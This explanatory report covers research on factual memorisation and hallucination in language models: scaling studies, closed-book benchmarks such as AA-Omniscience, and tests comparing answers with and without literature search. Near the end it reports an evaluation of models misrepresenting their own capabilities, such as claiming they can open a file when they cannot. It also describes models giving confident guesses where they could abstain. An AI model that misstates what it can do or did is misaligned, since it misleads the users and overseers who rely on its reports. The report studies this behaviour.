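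Irrelevant text in the training data makes facts harder to memorise. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of useless text with one part of useful text, the models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge if each fact was presented 100 times, but only 1.3 times less if it was presented 1,000 times. Adding a special token to the start of the useful passages reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold loss. In real training text, putting the name of a reliable website at the top of each of its pages could plausibly have a similar effect.

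In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on real facts from a table of 10 million companies and from the public database Wikidata. The number of facts a model could memorise grew in proportion to its size. It also grew with the number of passes through the data, levelling off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35 passes, the model they tested could memorise almost nothing accurately. Lu, Li and colleagues estimated that memorising all 15 billion facts in Wikidata would take a model with 1,000 billion weights and 100 passes. Openly available models have since exceeded that size, but pretraining usually makes only about one pass through its text.

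Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that such studies underestimate capacity because they train models too briefly and tune their settings too little. They presented each fact up to 40,000 times and searched for the narrowest one-layer model that memorised every fact. A model's width is the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token. For sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the width needed grew with the logarithm of the number of facts, so each doubling added the same small amount to the width.

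This is consistent with the counting theorem. Each of these models has a table with a list of numbers for every entity and relation, and in this experiment the table grows with the number of facts. Basareh and colleagues report its size separately from that of the other weights. For a large set of random facts, those other weights would have too few possible settings to hold the information, so much of it must be in the table. The method also needs thousands of presentations, so it doesn't help with a fact that appears in one article.

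### Facts that follow from other facts

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model that has learned a fact in one direction, such as from a company to its registration number, needs less capacity to learn the reverse. They trained a 41-million-parameter model on both directions of the same facts, and compared it with a model trained on one set of facts forwards and an unrelated set backwards. Both models memorised about the same share of their training facts, so knowing one direction gave no visible help with the other.

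The result was similar for facts that follow by calculation. Models that learned the longitudes of companies and the differences between those longitudes did no better than models that learned differences between unrelated companies. The exception was that models could memorise related attributes of the same company, such as its type and the code for that type, more easily together than apart.

If scientific facts behave the same way, a model may give a compound's melting point correctly but fail to name the compound when given the melting point. It may also need to memorise separately which of two compounds has the higher melting point, unless it recalls both values and compares them in its answer.

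Basareh and colleagues found the opposite for artificial data. Their models needed less capacity when relations worked in both directions, or when two facts implied a third. They used different data from Lu and colleagues and allowed up to 40 times as many presentations of each fact, compared with the 1,000 passes Lu and colleagues used for these tests. Models may therefore be able to use such connections, but only after far more repetition than a rare scientific fact receives.

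### Why larger models keep what they rarely encounter

Limited capacity does not fully explain why small models miss rare material. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied simple networks that could learn each of 32 artificial tasks but were trained on a mixture of all of them. The narrow networks learned the common tasks but failed on the rare ones, even with ten times more training.

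To find out why, they withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps and then presented it in one concentrated batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. After each batch, a narrow network improved at the task, then lost the improvement as training on common tasks changed the same weights. A wide network had already learned the common tasks well enough that training on them changed its weights only slightly, so it kept part of what it had learned about the rare task and added to it with the next batch.

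Huang and colleagues then repeated the test with OLMo language models of 4 million to 4 billion weights, trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two invented tasks, at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. In one task, the model had to compare two arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order. In the other, it had to do addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. They also solved examples they had not been trained on, which means they had learned the rule.

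The weight changes fitted this explanation. In a model with 20 million weights, the changes caused by ordinary text often pointed in the same direction as those for the comparison task, or in the opposite direction, and so disturbed what the model had learned. In a model with 1 billion weights, the two sets of changes were almost independent.

These experiments concern rules that a model can learn from many different examples, not single facts such as a date. Huang and colleagues did not test models above 4 billion weights, and they present their explanation as one of several for why larger models do better. Still, the experiments by Lu and colleagues support the same conclusion for facts, because when a model learned one set of facts after another, the later facts overwrote many of the earlier ones.

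### Frequency and recall in released models

Kandpal and colleagues reported in 2023 that models answer questions about a subject more accurately when more of their training documents mention it. They also found that accuracy on rare facts rises with model size. Later researchers found both patterns in newer models and with scientific material.

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. A program checked each of the 8,913 references against scholarly databases and gave it a score between 0 and 1 based on its title, authors, year, journal and identifier. For 16 models of known size, model size and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60 per cent of the variation in score. In three of the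 four model families, a tenfold increase in size raised the score by 0.22 to 0.24. A tenfold increase in publications on the topic raised it by about 0.08.

The strong effect of model size fits Kalai and Vempala's suspicion that limited capacity causes invented references. But Smith and colleagues did not train the models, and the number of publications is only a stand-in for how often a given paper appears in the training text. A model asked about a broad field can also pick its most famous papers, which makes the task easier. Allen-Zhu and Li controlled how often facts were repeated in training, so their experiments are better evidence that repetition causes recall, though only for facts about invented people.

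Factual recall still seems to depend on model size, despite newer training methods. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested models from many companies on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Among 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, size explained 91 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Among 100 open models with known release dates, newer models did not recall significantly more of the facts than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved greatly at reasoning. Even the largest open model could not reliably name both the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

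The correlation with model size is probably inflated, because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one did not. The finding about release dates is less susceptible to this problem because it compares models of equal size.

### Teaching a finished model new facts

A developer could fine-tune a model on facts it lacks about a subject. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how this affects the knowledge the model already has. They fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, and varied the share of examples whose answers it did not already know. The model learned these examples much more slowly than the others, and its hallucinations increased in proportion to the number of them it had learned.

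Because the researchers controlled that share, the result shows that the unfamiliar examples caused the increase. The follow-up study *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two explanations for this effect. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model cannot answer a question, it imitates how its training examples responded to unfamiliar questions. If they gave confident answers, so does the model. On this account, examples that reply "I don't know" should teach it to abstain. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that newly learned answers also become more probable in contexts where they do not belong.

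To measure a different kind of damage, Houliston and colleagues fine-tuned six models, with 135 million to 8 billion weights, on between 500 and 50,000 invented facts. Some versions had to memorise the facts, and others learned to query a database for them. The researchers then tested the models on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a text.

The models that learned to query kept their scores almost unchanged. In the runs with 500 facts, each kept at least 98 per cent of its original score. Memorising lowered scores, most of all in small models with many facts, though larger models also declined beyond about 10,000 facts. Learning to query took fewer than 20 training steps regardless of how many facts the database held, while memorising took longer as the number of facts grew. However, a model that has memorised a fact can answer without the delay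 and cost of a tool call.

Houliston and colleagues attribute the damage partly to limited capacity, but their own figures suggest that the models did not run out of it. Fifty thousand of these facts take about 390,000 bits. At 2 bits per weight, that is less than 0.2 per cent of the smallest model's capacity and a few thousandths of one per cent of the largest model's. It is more likely that the updates for the new facts disturb weights that the model uses for other things, as in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

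HellaSwag does not measure hallucination, so it is not known whether training on database queries also avoids the increase in hallucination that Gekhman and colleagues found. There is reason to expect that it does, because in the query examples the database returns the value before the model has to state it. The model is therefore trained to copy an answer from its context instead of producing one it has not learned.

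## Tests of scientific knowledge without tools

Researchers measure how often widely used models are wrong by giving them closed-book tests, in which a model must answer without tools or documents. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe one such test in *AA-Omniscience*. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models and adds new ones to its results as they come out.

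### Questions and measures

The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program running on GPT-5 writes the questions from academic and industry sources and discards ambiguous ones. It also tests them on models from several companies so that the final set is hard for leading models.

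Each answer is short, usually a name, date or number. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly correct, 28.0 counts as wrong, and a reply stating that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. A second language model grades the replies.

Jackson and colleagues give the models no context and no tools. They instruct each model to admit when it does not know, because that is better than a wrong answer. They then calculate three measures:

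- accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all answers that were not correct (wrong, partly correct or not attempted)
- net score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct answer adds. This is the same penalty that the scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues sets for a confidence threshold of 0.5, except that here the models are not told its size. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. Even the model that abstained most often attempted 42 per cent of the questions.

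The hallucination rate is a percentage of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. A rate of 69 per cent means that the model gave a wrong answer to 69 per cent of those questions and a partial answer or none to the rest.

### Results in November 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy for the models and 600 that it had already published, added new ones and corrected others. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable.

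In early November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 per cent. Since its net score was 46, it must have given 68 − 46 = 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. It failed to answer 32 correctly, so its hallucination rate was 22/32, or about 69 per cent.

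Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. If it answered *x* questions in 100 correctly, it answered 0.11 × (100 − *x*) wrongly. The correct answers minus the wrong ones must equal 54, so there were about 58.6 correct answers and 4.6 wrong ones. The table shows the rounded results, with the errors expressed as a percentage in three ways.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
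|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Partly correct or not attempted | 10 | 36 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 22% | 5% |
| Wrong, as a share of correct and wrong answers | 24% | 7% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers that were not correct (the hallucination rate) | 69% | 11% |

The second percentage is the most useful to someone reading an answer. On these questions, about one in four definite answers from Fable 5.1 was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen from Gemini 4 Carbon.

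### Why a more accurate model can have a worse rate

This is partly because the rate is calculated only over the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that answers more questions correctly therefore has a higher rate for the same number of errors. With 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, the rate is 50 per cent (20 of 40) for a model that gets 60 right and 80 per cent (20 of 25) for one that gets 75 right.

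This effect explains little of the difference between the two models. If Fable 5.1 had made only as many errors as Gemini 4 Carbon, its rate would have been about 14 per cent. Its actual rate is 69 per cent, mainly because it seldom abstains.

Answering when uncertain also raises accuracy, because some of those answers turn out to be right. Fable 5.1's lead in knowledge may therefore be smaller than its lead in accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon left about 36% of the questions unanswered or only partly answered. It would have matched Fable 5.1's accuracy if it had fully answered them all and got a quarter right.

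Which model did better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 68 to 59. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer, which would put the two models almost level, at about 57 and 56. With a penalty of 3 points, Fable 5.1 would score 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. A chemist who checks every value in a handbook loses little from a wrong suggestion, but one who copies values straight into a calculation would be better off with Gemini 4 Carbon, the more cautious model.

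The same trade-off appears between successive models from one company. On the original test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 65.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 67.2 per cent for Fable 5.1, with hallucination rates of 63.6 and 72.6 per cent. These figures imply that wrong answers rose from 22.0 to 23.8 per 100 questions, matching the increase in correct answers, so the net score did not change. Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points over Opus 4.8, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* notes that it also answered more often when it was uncertain.

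The hallucination rate can also understate progress. When the test came out in November 2025, GPT-5 at its high setting had an accuracy of 39 per cent and a hallucination rate of 81 per cent, which means 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. By September 2026, Fable 5.1 gave about 24, half as many, but its hallucination rate was still 73 per cent. The best net score on the original test rose from 4.8 at launch to 33 in spring 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, and then to 44 in September.

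Conversely, a model may have a low hallucination rate because it is cautious, even if it knows little. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights. A model can achieve such a rate by declining to answer hard questions, which makes it safe but not very useful unless it can look things up.

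### Science and health questions

Models differ in which subjects they answer reliably. At launch, xAI's Grok 4 had the best net score in health and in science, engineering and mathematics, while Claude 4.1 Opus led overall. The smaller Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science but only sixteenth overall. An overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to choosing a model for science questions. Jackson and colleagues compare models within each domain on a relative scale, which identifies the leaders but does not give their error rates. They also warn that the 600 questions they published are too few for reliable results on a single domain.

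Safety measures make scores on science questions harder to interpret. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against harmful requests in fields including biology and chemistry, and its software can pass a flagged question to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened in about 8 per cent of the tasks across its tests, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. Fable 5's results therefore partly reflect Opus 4.8's answers. Fable 5.1 works similarly.

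The effect can be large on a test of only science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from the testing company Vals AI on GPQA Diamond. Fable 5 scored 93 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 had refused, and 56 per cent when refusals counted as failures. AA-Omniscience counts a refusal as not attempted. Without a second model to answer them, refusals on safety grounds would therefore lower the hallucination rate even if the model could not identify the questions it was likely to get wrong.

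### The relation to model size

Jackson and colleagues found that, among openly available models, larger ones were more accurate, which agrees with Li's finding that size strongly predicts factual recall. Larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Some small models, such as NVIDIA's 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano, had better net scores than models of similar or larger size because they abstained more often.

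Newer models show an even wider spread. According to arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, had a rate of 94 per cent on the leaderboard in June 2026, while GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, had 28 per cent. A plausible explanation is that size mostly determines how much a model can recall, while post-training mostly determines whether it abstains when recall fails. These comparisons cannot confirm this, because the models also differ in their training text, design and post-training.

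### Asking models how confident they are

AA-Omniscience records only whether a model answers, so an answer given with 55 per cent confidence counts the same as one given with 99 per cent. In *HLE-Diamond*, a newer closed-book test, models give an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. The test revises Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI compiled. Half of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions test knowledge and half test reasoning, and 272 include an image.

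Confidence scores can distinguish models with equal accuracy. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 answered 59 per cent of the questions correctly on the earlier Humanity's Last Exam. Imagine two models with that accuracy on 100 questions:

- The first states 90 per cent confidence on 50 questions and gets 45 right. On the other 50 it states 28 per cent and gets 14 right.
- The second states 90 per cent confidence on all 100 and gets 59 right.

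The first model is calibrated. A reader who ignored its low-confidence answers would be left with 5 errors in 50. The second model's confidence scores would not help the reader find any of its 41 errors.

Artificial Analysis collects the confidence scores but reports only accuracy, overall and for each half of HLE-Diamond. A wrong answer given with 10 per cent confidence therefore counts the same as one given with 100 per cent. The published results do not show how well calibrated current models are on scientific questions.

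### Applying the results to other questions

Closed-book tests are good evidence of how models compare on the same questions under the same instructions. Their error rates do not apply to ordinary use, because the questions are hard by design. Fable 5.1's rate of 22 errors per 100 questions is probably higher than its error rate on textbook facts, such as the melting point of gallium, and may be lower than its rate on details from little-cited papers. The choice of questions also affects the trend over time. Most models scored lower on version 1.1 than on the original only because Artificial Analysis had removed easy questions.

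AA-Omniscience uses short answers, which are easier to grade but leave out much of scientific work. A model that can name a compound's melting point may still make a faulty derivation or misreport a paper, and the test measures neither. Tests such as *HALLUHARD* cover longer answers with references. AA-Omniscience also largely omits new research, since fewer than 2 per cent of its original questions concerned facts first published in 2025. Jackson and colleagues add that all the questions are in English and that using GPT-5 to write them may favour related models.

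Hallucination rates from different tests are rarely comparable, because they depend on the questions, the test conditions and the denominator. The choice of denominator alone can give one set of answers a rate of 22, 24 or 69 per cent. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent for the model. Later the same day it changed the figure to 2 per cent and lowered the rate for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the models' performance. Astra and Fable 5.1 had net scores of 44 and 43 in September on the original AA-Omniscience, where both models faced the same questions, although their hallucination rates, measured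 differently, were 2 and 69 per cent.

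## Tests with and without search of the literature

Closed-book tests measure what a model can recall. To find out how much search adds, researchers give the same model the same questions with and without a search tool. Models with search do very well on short factual questions. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1 per cent on SimpleQA for GPT-5 Thinking with web search, while the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini scored 22 per cent without it. An estimated 3 per cent of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so the top score has little room to rise.

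Questions about what the scientific literature says on a topic are harder, because the answer may run to several paragraphs and each claim needs a supporting source.

### How retrieval works

One of the questions that Fan and colleagues put to models asks how survival analysis handles censored observations. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a relapse. An observation is censored if, for instance, a patient leaves the study before the event happens. A model with a literature search would typically answer in four steps:

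1. **Query.** The model turns the question into search terms, such as "survival analysis censored data regression".
2. **Ranking.** The search engine scores the documents or passages in its index against the query and returns the best matches.
3. **Selection.** Software cuts long documents into passages and adds the most relevant ones to the text the model reads, together with their titles, authors and addresses.
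4. **Answer.** The model continues this longer text, and cites the passages it draws on.

Search engines rank passages in two main ways. The older way counts the words that the query and the passage share, and gives more weight to rare words such as "censored" than to common ones such as "data". The newer way uses embeddings. A small model converts every passage, and then the query, into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

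With lists of only two numbers, the query might become (0.8, 0.6), a passage on patients who drop out of trials (0.6, 0.8), and a passage on censorship of the press (−0.6, 0.8). The engine multiplies the query's list by each passage's list, number by number, and adds up the products. The passage on trials scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the passage on the press scores 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The engine therefore ranks the passage on trials higher, even if it never uses the word "censored". Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

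Retrieval should remove errors of recall. The model can copy a paper's title, year and DOI from the search results, which is much easier than recalling them, so the number of times the paper appeared in the training text matters far less.

However, the remedy can fail at any step. If each of the first three steps succeeded nine times in ten, the right passage would reach the model only 73 per cent of the time. In the fourth step, the model isn't restricted to what it has read, so it can take one sentence from a passage and the next from memory, then put the same citation after both.

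### How Fan and colleagues checked claims against full papers

*HALLUHARD*, the test by Fan and colleagues, contains 250 research questions. GPT-5-mini wrote them from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, so that the papers could have been in the tested models' training data. Half of the papers had between 5 and 30 citations, and half had more than 1,000. The test also has 250 questions on legal cases, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on programming.

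Each conversation has three turns. After the model answers the opening question, a second language model plays the user and asks a natural follow-up, then another. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

A checking program, which also runs on GPT-5-mini, then extracts individual claims from the answers along with their citations. It searches for the cited work in up to five rounds and can download web pages and PDFs. It selects about 1,500 words from these that are most relevant to the claim, and decides whether the cited work exists with the details given and whether it fully supports the claim. If either answer is no, the claim counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the number of such claims divided by the number that the program could verify.

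One claim in the test was that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference was correct, but the cited paper states that the benchmark's answers should not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the error.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 research questions and sampled five claims from each answer, which gave up to 1,500 claims per model.

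Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers by hand, which took about ten hours. They agreed on 93.5 per cent of the references and 92.5 per cent of the judgements about content. The program's results matched their joint verdict on 97.0 per cent of the references and 87.9 per cent of the judgements about content.

Many of the disagreements arose because the program was stricter than the human checkers. It rejected one reference that they accepted, because the pages were given as 637–644 instead of 637–645. Another answer used sample questions for a physics class to illustrate a psychologist's advice on teaching. The program counted the claim as unsupported because the questions were not in the cited book. The program was also too lenient at times.

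The rates are therefore uncertain by several percentage points, and a more lenient checker would produce lower rates. The comparison between a model with search and the same model without it is more reliable, because the program applied the same standard to both.

### Results on research questions

Only two models have results both with and without search on these questions, because the checking program could not open the links that Gemini's search returned and the developers of the open models offered no built-in search. The table gives percentages of the checked claims. The last two rows follow from the published figures by subtraction and division.

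| | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hallucinated claims | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Reference failures | 28.1 | 6.4 | 38.6 | 7.0 |
| Content failures, as the program counts them | 73.8 | 51.6 | 83.9 | 29.5 |
| Correct reference but unsupported claim | 47.2 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 22.6 |
| The same, as a share of claims with a correct reference | 66 | 49 | 74 | 24 |

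Search substantially lowered the hallucination rate of both models. Letting GPT-5.2 reason before it answered, without search, lowered its rate only from 79.4 to 75.3 per cent.

When a reference fails, the program normally records a content failure too, because there is no verified source to support the claim. The 83.9 per cent for Opus 4.5 in the third row therefore includes most of the claims with a bad reference. Subtracting the reference failures from all hallucinated claims leaves those that cite a real work that does not support them.

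For GPT-5.2 Thinking, this remainder hardly changed, at 47.2 per cent of claims without search and 46.2 per cent with it. Its overall rate improved almost entirely because reference failures fell. Search did help somewhat with content, since many more claims had a correct reference and a smaller share of those were unsupported. For Opus 4.5, both kinds of failure fell sharply.

The errors that remain with search are harder to notice. Checking only that each cited work existed and that its details were right would have caught 37 per cent of the hallucinated claims GPT-5.2 Thinking made without search, but 12 per cent of those it made with search.

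Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models several times, so these percentages do not describe current products. They are better evidence of which errors search easily removes and which remain.

### Why unsupported claims persist

Fan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of failure to what is easy to find online. A paper's title is repeated on many web pages, but its detailed results usually appear only in the full text, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs.

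The models in the test could not open PDF files from the links their search returned. If a user asks for the dose of a drug in a clinical trial, and the search returns only an abstract saying that the drug reduced pain, the model can cite the paper correctly but must take the dose from memory or omit it. The checking program could open the PDF and find that the dose was wrong. This limit comes more from the search tool than from the model, and a developer could remove it.

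Opus 4.5's advantage may also be partly due to its choice of sources. Fan and colleagues report that Claude cited far more encyclopaedic sources, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. An encyclopaedia article usually opens as an ordinary web page, so the model can read the passage it cites. Opus 4.5's lower hallucination rate on these questions therefore does not establish that it was better at reading papers. A well-supported claim from an encyclopaedia may also be less useful to a scientist who needs the original result.

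Hallucination rates also rose from turn to turn in the conversations on research, medicine and law. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model builds on its earlier mistakes, since the whole conversation is part of the text it continues. Without search, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 incorrect references in later turns, or 20 per cent. Opus 4.5 repeated only 10 of 256, or 4 per cent, so repeated references alone are unlikely to explain the rise in every model. The follow-up questions may also have asked for finer details.

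### Rare items and invented ones

A model that could detect when it can't answer from memory could search or abstain instead. To test how well models do this, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. Some were about the authors, year, journal or DOI of real papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others were about the same details for papers that do not exist, such as "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials". The team also wrote similar questions about obscure and invented works of art.

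The models abstained more often on the invented items and did worse on the rare ones. This is surprising, since an invented paper has no correct answer. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title leaves no trace in the training text, while a rare paper leaves a few. The model therefore has some chance of being right about a rare paper, and tests that reward guessing favour an attempt. Bang and colleagues had similarly found that models can often identify things that do not exist.

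The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary how often the papers appeared in training. Either way, a model that passes a test with made-up papers may still invent the DOI of a real but little-known article.

GPT-5.2 Thinking abstained considerably more often than GPT-5.2 without reasoning, especially on rare items. DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. Reasoning before answering therefore does not reliably make a model abstain when it can't answer correctly.

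### Medicine, law and code

Search reduced hallucination on medical guidelines about as much as on research questions. Opus 4.5's hallucination rate fell from 85.6 to 29.2 per cent, and GPT-5.2 Thinking's fell from 74.0 to 48.8 per cent.

Search helped less on legal cases. With search, Opus 4.5's hallucination rate fell from 44.8 to 33.0 per cent, but GPT-5.2 Thinking's rose from 33.5 to 35.6 per cent. Without search, both models had been much more reliable on legal cases than on research papers, so there were fewer errors for search to correct.

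For programming questions, the checker looked for packages, functions and installation commands that do not exist. It judged whole answers instead of single claims, so these rates are not comparable with the others. With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate fell from 32.2 to 15.8 per cent, while Opus 4.5's rose from 25.7 to 29.0 per cent.

With 600 answers in each condition, a difference of 3.3 points could easily arise by chance, so the result is weak evidence that search made Opus 4.5 worse. It suggests, though, that search brought no large benefit. Fan and colleagues do not explain why, but they used the default settings, which normally let the model decide whether to search, so Opus 4.5 may have seldom searched when it wrote code.

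### Systems built for the scientific literature

Some researchers have built systems that search only scientific work, whereas a general web search also returns news, encyclopaedias and product pages. *OpenScholar* (2024) describes one such system, which combines a large collection of scientific papers, small retrieval models, and an openly available language model with 8 billion parameters. The system can use a company's search engine or language model but does not need one.

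*OpenScholar* tests its system on ScholarQABench, a set of questions that require synthesizing the literature. It compares the system with language models answering from memory, with ordinary retrieval systems, and with PaperQA2, an earlier system built for scientific papers. It reports better results than both the models without retrieval and the other retrieval systems.

GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, wrote good general answers without searching the literature but often gave citations that were inaccurate or did not exist. Connecting it to the OpenScholar retrieval system improved the correctness of its answers by 12 per cent. Since the language model stayed the same, this is good evidence that the retrieval system contributed to the improvement.

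The developers also asked experts to compare the systems' answers with 108 answers written by other experts. They preferred GPT-4o's answers without retrieval to the human ones in only 31 per cent of comparisons, mainly because GPT-4o covered too little of the relevant literature. Besides preventing errors, retrieval thus brings in work that the model would otherwise omit.

Expert preference is a different measure from Fan and colleagues' claim-by-claim check. A reader may prefer an answer because it is thorough and well organised, without opening every cited paper. The preference results are therefore better evidence of usefulness than of citation accuracy. The developers designed both the system and the test, and GPT-4o is now several generations old.

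### Developers' own figures

OpenAI has published error rates for everyday use of ChatGPT with browsing switched on. The charts that OpenAI released with GPT-5 in August 2025 cover four models:

| ChatGPT traffic, browsing on | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
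| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Models with search tools still differ in reliability. All four models could browse, but o3's share of incorrect claims was nearly three times that of GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking made almost as many correct claims per answer as o3, so its lower rate did not come from saying much less.

The 4.5 per cent is also far below the 52.6 per cent that Fan and colleagues measured for the newer GPT-5.2 Thinking with search. Much of the difference comes from the questions, since people ask ChatGPT about many familiar subjects, while half of Fan and colleagues' research questions came from little-cited papers. The standards also differ, because OpenAI counted only incorrect claims, while Fan and colleagues also counted true claims that the cited source did not support.

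On well-documented topics, search adds little to the models' accuracy because their training already covered the material. OpenAI tested five models with browsing on LongFact, which requires long factual answers, and FActScore, which requires biographies, and found hallucination rates of 0.6 to 5.7 per cent. According to Fan and colleagues, GPT-5 models had a rate of about 1 per cent on LongFact even without browsing. The measured benefit of search therefore depends on the topics tested, and is much larger for little-cited papers.

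*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post of September 2026, gives hallucination rates for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol that the company revised later that day. The rates come from an "internal hallucination benchmark", which seems to count misleading claims about what the model can do, such as saying that it can open a file when it cannot, rather than false claims about the world. OpenAI also describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" and writes that Astra is three times less likely to misrepresent its own capabilities, which matches the ratio of the two original rates, about 3 to 1. This reading would also help explain why Astra's rate is so far from those on AA-Omniscience.

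The same post also reports results on BrowseComp, a more direct test of search in which models must find obscure facts on the web. Astra scored 91.5 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8. Leading models are thus now very good at locating a short answer that someone has deliberately made hard to find, but the test does not measure whether each sentence of a long answer agrees with its source.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0 per cent with tools, compared with 59 per cent in the closed-book results from the same month. The gain of about 6 points is a rough estimate, because the two tests may have used different settings and the tools may have included more than search. But it is much smaller than the gains on research questions. Many of the exam's questions require difficult reasoning, and search is less helpful for that than for finding missing facts.

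### False material in the model's text

Search helps because models rely heavily on the text they are given. If that text is wrong, they can wrongly answer questions they would otherwise have got right.

*PHRBench* (2026) measures how models reason after false material has entered their text. It gives 18 models the same kind of questions with either truthful or hallucinated material added. The results for five of them are:

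| Model | Accuracy with true material | Accuracy with false material | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 44.7% | 16.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.5% | 48.4% | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.2% | 45.1% | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.5% | 48.3% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 42.3% | 9.5 |

GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the five models when given true material, and its accuracy fell the most when the material was false. It then scored below GPT-4o mini, a much smaller and older model. A model that is better at using the material it is given may also be easier to mislead, although five models are too few to establish this.

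The falls in accuracy between the condition with true material and the one with false material combine two possible effects. True material may raise a model's accuracy above what it would achieve unaided, and false material may lower it. The models also did not find this material through their own searches. The experiment in *PHRBench* is best read as a measure of how much accuracy depends on the quality of what a search returns.

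Fan and colleagues report hallucination rates that largely exclude errors that come from the sources themselves. They count an answer as grounded if it faithfully reports the source it cites, so an answer that accurately reports a mistaken paper would pass. They treat the retrieval of irrelevant documents as a separate kind of fault.

### Retracted papers

Journals retract articles when they find fraud or serious error, but copies stay online. A model can describe a retracted paper accurately and cite it correctly. Checking the reference and the content would then reveal no error, even though the result is no longer reliable.

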